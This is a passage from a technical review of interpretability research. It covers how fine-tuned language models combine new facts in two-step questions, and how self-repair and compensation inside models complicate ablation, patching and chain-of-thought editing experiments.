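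In the gelato question, the bridge entity should form by the end of the phrase "the country where gelato originated". Shi compared the model's state at that point with the states the original model has when it reads "Portugal" (the new entity) and "Italy" (the old one) in a neutral sentence. At layer 24 of Qwen2.5's 28 layers, the state was closer to the new entity in 23% of questions before fine-tuning and about 38% after it, so in most questions it was still closer to the old entity.

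Layer 24 matters because later tokens stop using this position at about that layer. Blocking attention to the position from layer 24 onward left 99% of correct answers intact, compared with 86% when the block began at layer 22. The distance measure is rough, because the unedited model's state was closer to the new entity in almost a quarter of the questions, even though that model had never learned the new facts.

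### Replacing the bridge state

Shi found stronger evidence by replacing only the state at the end of the bridge phrase with the original model's reading form of the new entity. On fill-in-the-blank versions of the questions, this raised accuracy from 21–28% to 54–55% in Qwen2.5, 35–45% in Llama-3 and 45–51% in Qwen3, depending on how the models had been fine-tuned. Inserting the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%.

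The reverse test used models that Shi had trained to form the new entity at this position. Putting the old entity back lowered their accuracy from 51–53% to 12–31%.

These tests show that the answer depends heavily on the state at the bridge phrase. Shi goes a little too far in also concluding that the second step is intact and only the bridge entity is wrong. The same replacement gave 57% to 68% in the unedited models, so fine-tuning probably did some damage elsewhere too. A state taken from the word "Portugal" may already contain related facts such as "Lisbon", so the repair doesn't show where the model looks up the capital.

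### Training toward the reading form

Shi's training method, LEGIBLE, adds a penalty when the state at the bridge phrase differs from the reading form:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}}=\frac{\lVert h_t(d)-e_t(o)\rVert^2}{\lVert e_t(o)\rVert^2}$$

Here $h_t(d)$ is the layer-$t$ state at the end of a description such as "the country of origin of gelato", and $e_t(o)$ is the original model's state at "Portugal" in "This is about Portugal". A second penalty, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}$, holds the same descriptions of three other subjects where they were, so that pizza does not become Portuguese as well. The full objective adds both to the ordinary training loss:

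$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}+3\,(\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}})$$

Training uses no two-step questions. In Qwen2.5, the distance between the state in the test question and the reading form of the new entity, measured as in $\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}}$, was 0.70 before the edit, 0.79 after ordinary fine-tuning, and 0.16 after LEGIBLE. The table shows accuracy on the 213 questions. CaKE is an earlier method that adds practice questions written by another model.

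| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, original facts | 54% | 51% | 52% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| CaKE | 27% | 34% | 31% |
| LEGIBLE | 71% | 62% | 63% |

The new facts therefore combined with old ones more often than the models' own facts did. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, LEGIBLE reached 78%, compared with 61% for the original facts and 38% for ordinary fine-tuning. On the half-invented questions from *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, it raised Llama-3's accuracy from 17% to 49%. Llama-3 scored 67% when the question named the bridge entity, which is roughly the most any method could achieve.

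Shi tested whether the target itself mattered by changing only what the bridge state had to resemble. The vector that makes the model output the new word gave 22–23%, and the word's input embedding gave 25–27%. A state from a prompt where the model had just read the name and was about to repeat it gave 49–67%. One state can evidently serve as both the reading form and the answer form, so the problem with fine-tuning is the missing reading form rather than the presence of an answer form.

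LEGIBLE still damages other knowledge. After an edit, the models correctly answered only 46% to 66% of the questions they had previously gotten right about the same relation for other subjects. Ordinary fine-tuning was worse, at 26% to 42%.

### The wrong form or the wrong layer?

Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) propose in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* that fine-tuning stores a usable fact in the wrong layers. They taught six Qwen and Llama models specialized facts about biomedicine and academic papers. The models recalled at least 97% of the facts but correctly answered only 5% to 18% of the questions that required chaining two of them.

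The researchers copied a model's state from one layer to another within the same question, as Biran and colleagues did in their back-patching experiments. With the best choice of layers, this raised accuracy by a factor of 2.2 to 6.2. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on biomedical questions rose from 12% to 50%, although a state from an unrelated fact also raised it to 19%. The researchers chose the layers using the right answers, so these figures are upper limits. Some of the useful states came from early layers, which means the facts had not simply formed too late.

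Dai and colleagues then trained models to make the subject's state at half depth resemble its state at three-quarter depth. This nearly doubled accuracy on chained questions in two Qwen models and raised it by about a fifth in two Llama models. In Shi's test, the same method scored 11% to 25%, below ordinary fine-tuning.

Dai and colleagues tested chains in which both facts were new to the model, while in Shi's test the model already knew the second fact. If the late layers hold Portugal mainly as a word to output, copying their state to an earlier layer would not supply the form the model uses when it reads the word, which it needs to look up a fact it already knew. That would explain the poor result in Shi's test, but nobody has applied both methods to both kinds of question.

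### The same entity in different contexts

A model should reach much the same internal state for France from "the country where Lyon is" as from "the country whose capital is Paris". *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* tested this in an eight-layer transformer trained from scratch on 40,000 facts about 2,000 symbolic entities. The two-step training questions used 95% of the facts. The network learned the other 5%, called the isolated facts, only as single statements.

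At several points in training, the researchers took the layer-5 state of the bridge entity in a two-step question and replaced it with a state of the same entity from a different fact. Early on, this usually made the answer wrong. As training continued, the answer stayed correct more often, and accuracy on new two-step questions rose at about the same time. States taken from isolated facts became interchangeable later, as accuracy rose on questions whose first step used such a fact. Random noise in the same place lowered accuracy, so the network was using the state. The timing alone does not prove that the greater consistency between states caused the improvement.

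Even with consistent internal states, accuracy stayed near chance throughout training when the second step used an isolated fact. On a direct question about that fact, the lower layers produced the answer and the upper layers only converted it into output, so the upper layers never learned to look up the fact from an entity's internal state. Training the upper layers on isolated facts in the form of internal vectors, without any two-step questions, substantially improved accuracy.

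A model may already have a lookup for a familiar second fact that accepts an internal state, but may not have one for a newly learned second fact. This would fit the pattern in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) gives a related explanation for networks that learn the two steps separately. Nothing in training requires these networks to use the same features for the bridge entity when it is the answer to the first step and when it is the subject of the second. Adding training examples that map each bridge entity to itself enabled the networks to combine the facts.

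### Learning how to answer before learning the fact

A model can recall even a single new fact under one wording but not another. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) trained two copies of Pythia-410M on the capitals of 1,000 fictional countries. One copy saw only statements such as "The capital of A is B". The other saw the same facts in five forms, including "Capital of A: B" and a question with its answer. Both copies were then trained identically on 1,000 new countries, using only statements. The table shows how often each copy produced the new capitals.

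| Prompt | Statements only in the first stage | Five forms in the first stage |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |

The models received the same training on X, so the differences come from what they had learned earlier about other countries. The earlier training helped most on prompts that closely resembled one of the five forms, such as the list prompt, which differs from "Capital of A: B" mainly by a dash. The earlier facts did not need to be correct or even about capitals. First-stage training on currencies brought the average for the list and "The capital of X:" prompts to 94%.

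Jang and colleagues traced the effect to the state at the last token before the answer. In the copy trained only on statements, moving this state from the statement prompt into the list prompt raised accuracy from 0% to 96.3%, and the opposite swap lowered it from 99.7% to 2.3%. A state from a question about a different country worked almost as well (95.1%), so the state did not supply the answer itself. They made these swaps at layer 4, where most of the effect may come from changing the final colon to "is", because a state from a prompt that named no country still gave 73% accuracy. At layer 6, a state from a prompt with no country gave only 2%, while states from prompts about other countries gave 70% to 78%.

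The state also matters during training. Jang and colleagues trained a model on the usual statements while shifting this state toward the one produced by another form. Afterwards, with no intervention, the model completed "The capital of X:" correctly 94.3% of the time, up from 2.4%. Training with a random shift raised accuracy only to 10.0%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, even a random shift raised accuracy from 48% to 72%, and the targeted shift raised it to 99%.

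None of these prompts required two steps, but they suggest another obstacle for new facts, since the wording of a phrase like "the country where gelato originated" may not match the training sentence. However, wording doesn't seem to explain Shi's results, because LEGIBLE did about as well on questions whose bridge phrase had never appeared in training (69% in Qwen2.5) as on the others (75%).

### One shared location or several copies

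Because of the layer constraint, an ordinary transformer may need to store "Portugal's capital is Lisbon" twice, once in an early layer for questions that name Portugal and again in a later layer for questions where it must first work out that the country is Portugal. Changing one copy would not change the other.

In *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking*, Niu (2026) built small networks that avoid this by storing facts in a memory they can read several times. The memory consists of 128 small subnetworks, and a router chooses among them based on the network's current internal state. In one design, three layers run four times, with a memory lookup after each of the first three rounds. The first lookup finds the bridge entity, and the second uses it to find the answer.

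In this design, each fact Niu tested used the same subnetwork whether it was needed as the direct answer or as a second step. Suppressing that subnetwork lowered recall of the fact to 17% on average, while suppressing other subnetworks had almost no effect. When Niu replaced the information about the bridge entity with information from another question, the answer changed to match in 92% to 99.5% of cases.

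Niu then edited individual facts and asked two-step questions that depended on them. For example, if an edit moves Ana from France to Spain, the model should now answer that the capital of her country is Madrid. The table gives the share of two-step answers that changed correctly, counting only edits that had changed the direct answer. The ranges cover five training runs.

| | No shared memory | Shared memory |
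|---|---|---|
| 12 separate layers | 0–3% | 71–96% |
| 3 layers run four times | 4–30% | 78–92% |

Running the same layers repeatedly was enough for a network to learn two-step questions, but without the memory, few edits carried over to those questions. The comparison is somewhat uneven because Niu located the stored facts in detail only in the repeating network with memory, so better-chosen edits might carry over more often in the other networks. Edits also sometimes changed other facts that shared a subnetwork with the edited one, from about 5% of the least similar facts to 50% of the most similar.

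Some results hint that larger models store separate copies of a fact. Shi also tested AlphaEdit, which changes early feed-forward weights that respond to the subject's name. The edited models answered 30% to 58% of questions correctly when the edited fact was the first step and the question named its subject. Accuracy fell to 2% to 12% when the edited fact was the second step and the model had to work out the subject. We would expect this if the edit reached only the copy used for named subjects. Ordinary fine-tuning did much better when the new fact came last (81% to 89%), but in that case the correct answer was the word the model had just been trained to produce.

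### Do the small networks predict larger models?

The evidence for the bridge state carries over best to ordinary pretrained models, because Shi's replacements worked in ones with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Niu does not claim this for the shared memory. Niu's networks learned only symbolic facts, with many two-step examples, and nobody has shown that an ordinary pretrained model stores each fact in one place that both steps use.

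Some large models have a separate memory that, unlike Niu's router, cannot use a result that exists only as an internal state. Gao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Atoms, Not Knowledge*, wrote facts into tables whose rows the model selects using the tokens in the text. A question that never names Portugal does not look up the rows for "Portugal", even if the model has worked out that the country is Portugal.

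Gao and colleagues conclude that facts added by fine-tuning do not combine, but their main experiment cannot show that. They wrote 50 two-step chains into a model with 124 million parameters. On average, it recalled 47% of the first facts and 54% of the second, and answered 26% of the two-step questions. They treat 25%, the product of the two recall rates, as the score expected if the model did not combine facts. But a model that combined facts perfectly would also score about 25% if it recalled each fact independently at those rates, because it would need both facts to answer.

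Gao and colleagues' other comparison has the same problem. Naming the bridge entity in the prompt raised accuracy from 26% to 54% in one run, which they take as evidence that the model fails to retrieve facts for reasoning. The model recalled 56% of the second facts in that run. Naming the bridge entity removes the need for the first fact, so accuracy should rise to about 56% even in a model that composes perfectly. Facts written into the 320-million-row table of a 177-billion-parameter Qwen model were too weak for a useful test. The model answered none of six two-step questions, but it also failed when the prompt named the bridge entity.

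A better test would score only the chains for which a model recalls both facts. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) did this for two-step questions, such as asking for the birthday of a person's friend. Its models correctly answered up to 97% of the single questions about a held-out group of people, but almost always failed to combine two answers even when they had given each one correctly.

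## Can a test change the mechanism it is meant to detect?

Much of the evidence about stored states comes from experiments that alter a state or a written step and then check the answer. Such a test is easy to interpret if the rest of the model works as it did before. But later layers take the altered state as input, so their output can also change, sometimes in a way that compensates for the alteration. The test may then measure how well the model performs without a state, even if it normally uses that state.

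### Later layers that fill the gap

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in Chinchilla 7B, a language model from Google DeepMind, using 1,209 factual prompts. They measured each layer's direct effect, which is how much its output directly adds to the logit of the model's top answer. They then ablated the layer by replacing its output with one from another prompt. This usually lowered the logit by less than the direct effect, which should have been the minimum drop. In one example, ablating the attention block in layer 18 made the one in layer 20 contribute more. Late feed-forward blocks, which normally lowered the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes made up for about 70% of the drop.

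One earlier explanation for backups was dropout, a training method that favors them by randomly switching off parts of a network. Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single attention heads in GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA models on ordinary text. They defined it as

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

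If a head adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit and removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair varied widely from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

Part of this self-repair comes from normalization. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final state by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the state, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions to the logits grow. Suppose the right answer's logit is 10, of which the head supplies 0.5, and removing the head makes normalization enlarge the rest by 2%. The new logit is 1.02 × 9.5 = 9.69, so the loss is 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that normalization explains up to about 30% of self-repair on average.

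Here is how these effects could combine in Ana's case. The numbers are hypothetical contributions to the logit of "France".

| Source | Normal run | Storage-reading head ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Head that reads the stored "France" | 2.0 | 0 |
| Backup head that starts from "Lyon" | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Later neurons that lower the top answer | −0.4 | 0 |
| Change from normalization | 0 | 0.3 |
| Total | 1.7 | 1.5 |

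The ablation costs only 0.2, so the head looks unimportant. In the normal run, however, it supplied nearly all the support for "France".

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case in GPT-2 small, where the model has to complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Removing three heads that copy the name lowered Mary's margin over John only from 2.57 to 2.29, because the contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Removing the three heads while holding the backups at their normal outputs lowered the margin by a further 0.57.

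Degrading a head can be enough to trigger compensation. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found compensation in Pythia-410M when the weights of certain heads were stored at low precision, which left those heads active but less accurate.

### A response that was there all along

Terms like "backup" suggest that a component switches on when another fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the response is already present in the normal run. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the answer. The researchers changed the signal in these neurons by degrees and measured the contribution $E$ of other components, most of which followed a straight line:

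$$E(\lambda)=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 in the normal run, 0 when the signal is removed, and −1 when the signal has its value for the opposite answer, while the slope $\gamma$ stays fixed. A component that contributes 1.7 on its own and has a slope of −1.1 would contribute 0.6 in the normal run and 1.7 after the ablation. These figures are close to those for GPT-2's backup heads, but the ablation doesn't change the rule this component follows.

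Of the 81 components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the response at strengths in between. A component that switched on at a threshold would not fit a line so well. Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the compensation in these tests. In GPT-2 small, on the same kind of task as the Mary and John example, seven of the ten heads that the edits could reach also followed the rule, all with negative slopes. The rest of the evidence comes from true-or-false questions, for which Ahmad and colleagues chose components that write words related to truth or falsehood. Backups in other tasks may therefore work differently.

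### Altering one number in a written sum

A written chain of thought can raise the same problem. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, sums of two three-digit numbers. They put the model's reasoning into a standard form and made 256 versions with different numbers. For 111 + 435, the chain reads: 111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546. It then states the total twice.

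The researchers changed a number in one step and recorded what the model wrote next. For example, if they changed the second 511 to 611, a model that relies on that number should write 641. Across five kinds of step, the model followed the altered number 39.3% of the time on average. When it only had to copy the total, it followed the altered total about half the time.

They then let the model continue freely. Two people labeled 60 continuations, and a language model labeled all 3,072.

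| Continuation | What the model does | People | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | Points out the error and fixes it | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Follow-through | Carries the error into a wrong final answer | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| Recovery | Adds a step that cancels the error | 10.0% | 15.7% |
| Override | Reasons with the error, then gives the right answer anyway | 13.3% | 6.0% |

In one recovery, the model had to compute 252 + 175, but its chain contained a 500. It subtracted 325 and reached 427. Kang and colleagues regard recovery and override as justifications of an answer the model already had. Correction is harder to interpret, because the model might have checked the step or only noticed that it conflicted with an answer it had already worked out. The human figures are also less certain than 60 cases would suggest, because the continuations came from only five sums.

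### Middle layers and frozen attention

Next, Kang and colleagues tested the second addition, 511 + 30, by replacing the number's internal state, one layer at a time, with the state from another problem's chain. The model mostly wrote the altered result when the replacement was in layers 5 to 19, and mostly wrote the original when it was in earlier or later layers.

Another experiment changed the number in the text but controlled the model's attention. The researchers recorded how strongly each token attended to earlier ones in 20 other sums, with and without an altered number. They then made the model use these attention weights on the 256 original sums, each with one altered number.

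| Attention weights | Model follows the altered number |
|---|---|
| Free to change | 21.1% |
| From other runs with an altered number | 14.7% |
| From runs without any alteration | 73.3% |

Kang and colleagues infer that early layers detect a problem with the number, attention then shifts away from it, and the model gets the result another way. If so, 21.1% is a large underestimate of how much the model relies on the written number in an ordinary chain.

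### Does the model notice the error?

By layer 20, the position that writes the result has probably already read the number from lower layers, so a change at the number's own token comes too late to affect the result. This would explain the upper end of the layer window without any detection.

The lower end is more informative, but a middle-layer state may contain more than a number. The state for 611 comes from a chain for a different problem, such as 111 + 535. By layer 10, it could also contain information about that problem's total, which would support the altered result. Replacing the state in every layer up to a chosen one gave a similar pattern, which suggests that the important change happens at the altered number but does not rule out this extra information.

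The attention experiment avoids that problem because it changes the text. The condition that uses attention weights from altered runs also shows that forcing attention does not by itself make the model follow the number. This control gives weaker support at other steps. At the first addition, forced attention often made the model write wrong numbers that resembled the original or the altered result. At one copying step, the model followed the altered number less often with either set of forced weights than with free attention.

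A simpler explanation comes from an additional test by Kang and colleagues. The chain contains 511 twice, once as the result of the first addition and once as an input to the second. They changed one copy or both:

| Number changed to 611 | Model writes 641 |
|---|---|
| First copy | 9.4% |
| Second copy | 21.1% |
| Both copies | 100% |

When both copies change, the model follows the error every time, even though the chain still contains the false statement 111 + 400 = 611 and the question still gives the right numbers. So an error alone is not enough to make the model use another route. A fixed rule that favors values supported by more than one source would explain all three results. Changing only one copy creates a conflict that an ordinary chain does not have, with the other copy and the question both supporting the original result.

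The final answer showed the same pattern. Changing only the last copy of the total never changed the answer, while changing both of the last two copies changed it 99.2% of the time.

The model also seems to use both routes at once instead of switching cleanly from one to the other. In many runs, the original and altered results both had substantial probability, so the edit changed the routes' relative weight. This is compatible with the fixed responses that Ahmad and colleagues describe.

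Kang and colleagues looked for an internal signal of doubt. When they subtracted a direction that makes models backtrack, the models followed the altered number 56.6% of the time, up from 21.1%. Subtracting random directions had no meaningful effect. But the states of altered and unaltered numbers hardly differed along the backtracking direction, and the researchers call the result inconclusive.

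Other studies also provide little evidence that models recognize tampering. Napa and colleagues found that four larger reasoning models did no better than chance at detecting changes to their chains of thought unless the prompt warned them. The models could often locate an irrelevant inserted step, but almost never a deleted or paraphrased one. A model could still respond to a conflict that it cannot report. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) used a probe to distinguish correct from incorrect reasoning, and it scored 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They conclude that this signal reflects the quality of the reasoning but cannot be used to redirect it. Detecting a sign of an error inside a model therefore would not show that the sign causes a change of route.

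The attention result is good evidence that altering one number changes how GPT-OSS-20B uses it, at least at this step. The evidence is not enough to support the stronger claim that the model notices an intervention. The mixed results may also depend on the set-up. With other prompts, and in a smaller DeepSeek model, most steps followed the altered number either almost always or almost never.

### Later loops that restore the answer

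*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* follows a similar effect as it develops inside a model. Ouro-2.6B runs the same 48 layers four times. The researchers repeated the concept swaps of Gurnee and colleagues, for example replacing France with China, and checked whether the answer changed to match. They varied which loops received the swap:

| Loops with the swap | Answer changes to match |
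|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 4 | 38% |
| 2 only | 21% |
| 3 only | 29% |
| 4 only | 25% |

When a swap in loop 2 alone failed, the new answer typically ranked 7th at the end of that loop. By the end of loop 4, it had fallen to 44th and the original answer was back in first place. The study concludes that later loops rederive the content from the context and partly restore the original answer.

No loop follows loop 4, so the failures there need another explanation. The original answer already ranked first when loop 4 began, and the swap typically raised the new answer only to 11th. An edit can therefore fail because the model undoes it or because the edit comes after the original answer is well established.

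Ablation shows that this recovery has limits. Removing one concept direction in loop 2 left all 42 correct answers intact, but removing the ten directions that best described the state left only 6. Removing ten random directions did much less damage. Loop 3 can work only from the states that loop 2 passes on, so the narrow edit probably left enough related information to rebuild the concept, while the wider edit probably removed too much. A test that removed only one direction would have suggested that the model did not use what loop 2 computed.

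Another looped model, Huginn, recomputes its results in ordinary runs too. It repeats a block of four layers 16 times and receives the encoded question again each time. An intermediate result can stay readable through all 16 rounds without being stored, because the model keeps deriving it from the encoded question. When researchers replaced the encoded question with another partway through, the final answer changed to fit the new question in all 30 tests. When they removed the encoded question from round 8 onward, the intermediate result became unreadable almost at once.

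### Natural use and the capacity to cope

When later components can respond to an ablation, it measures the effect that remains after they have compensated. This suits an engineer who wants to know whether deleting a state will change the answer, but it is a poor measure of how much the state contributed before the deletion.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show how the effect of corrupting a state differs from the effect of restoring it. Suppose the right answer's margin is 3 when both a stored state and a direct route carry the right information, 2 when only one does, and 0 when neither does. Corrupting the stored state in a normal run costs 1. Restoring it in a run where both are corrupted gains 2. The difference is an interaction:

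$$3-2-2+0=-1$$

The first patch measures the state's separate effect plus this interaction, or 2 − 1 = 1. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the interaction tends to grow with the size of the change, so a small change isolates the state's separate effect better than a large one.

Other changes to an experiment help to separate natural use from the capacity to cope:

| Design | What it separates |
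|---|---|
| Hold later components and normalization at their normal values | A state's contribution from the response to losing it |
| Apply the edit at several strengths | A steady response from one that starts at a threshold |
| Change every copy of a written value | Use of the value from the handling of a conflict |
| Edit every later layer or loop as well | A value the model ignores from one it restores |

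Researchers also need to measure what weakening one route does by itself, as Niwa and colleagues did for facts that change over time.

These designs also have drawbacks. Holding a backup at its normal output while removing the component it depends on creates a combination that never occurs in an ordinary run. Editing a value in every copy or every loop can overpower a route that normally matters, so a successful edit shows that the model can use the value, but not how much the model relies on that value in an ordinary run.

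For written reasoning, researchers can avoid some of these problems by using text the model wrote itself. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) samples many continuations from the same point and selects those with the property under study. In decision-making tasks, inserting text by hand had small and unstable effects compared with this method. For the sums, researchers could collect chains in which GPT-OSS-20B miscopied a number on its own and check whether the next result followed the error. Such errors are probably rare in three-digit addition, so harder sums would be a better place to look. They may also occur mostly when the model is already uncertain.
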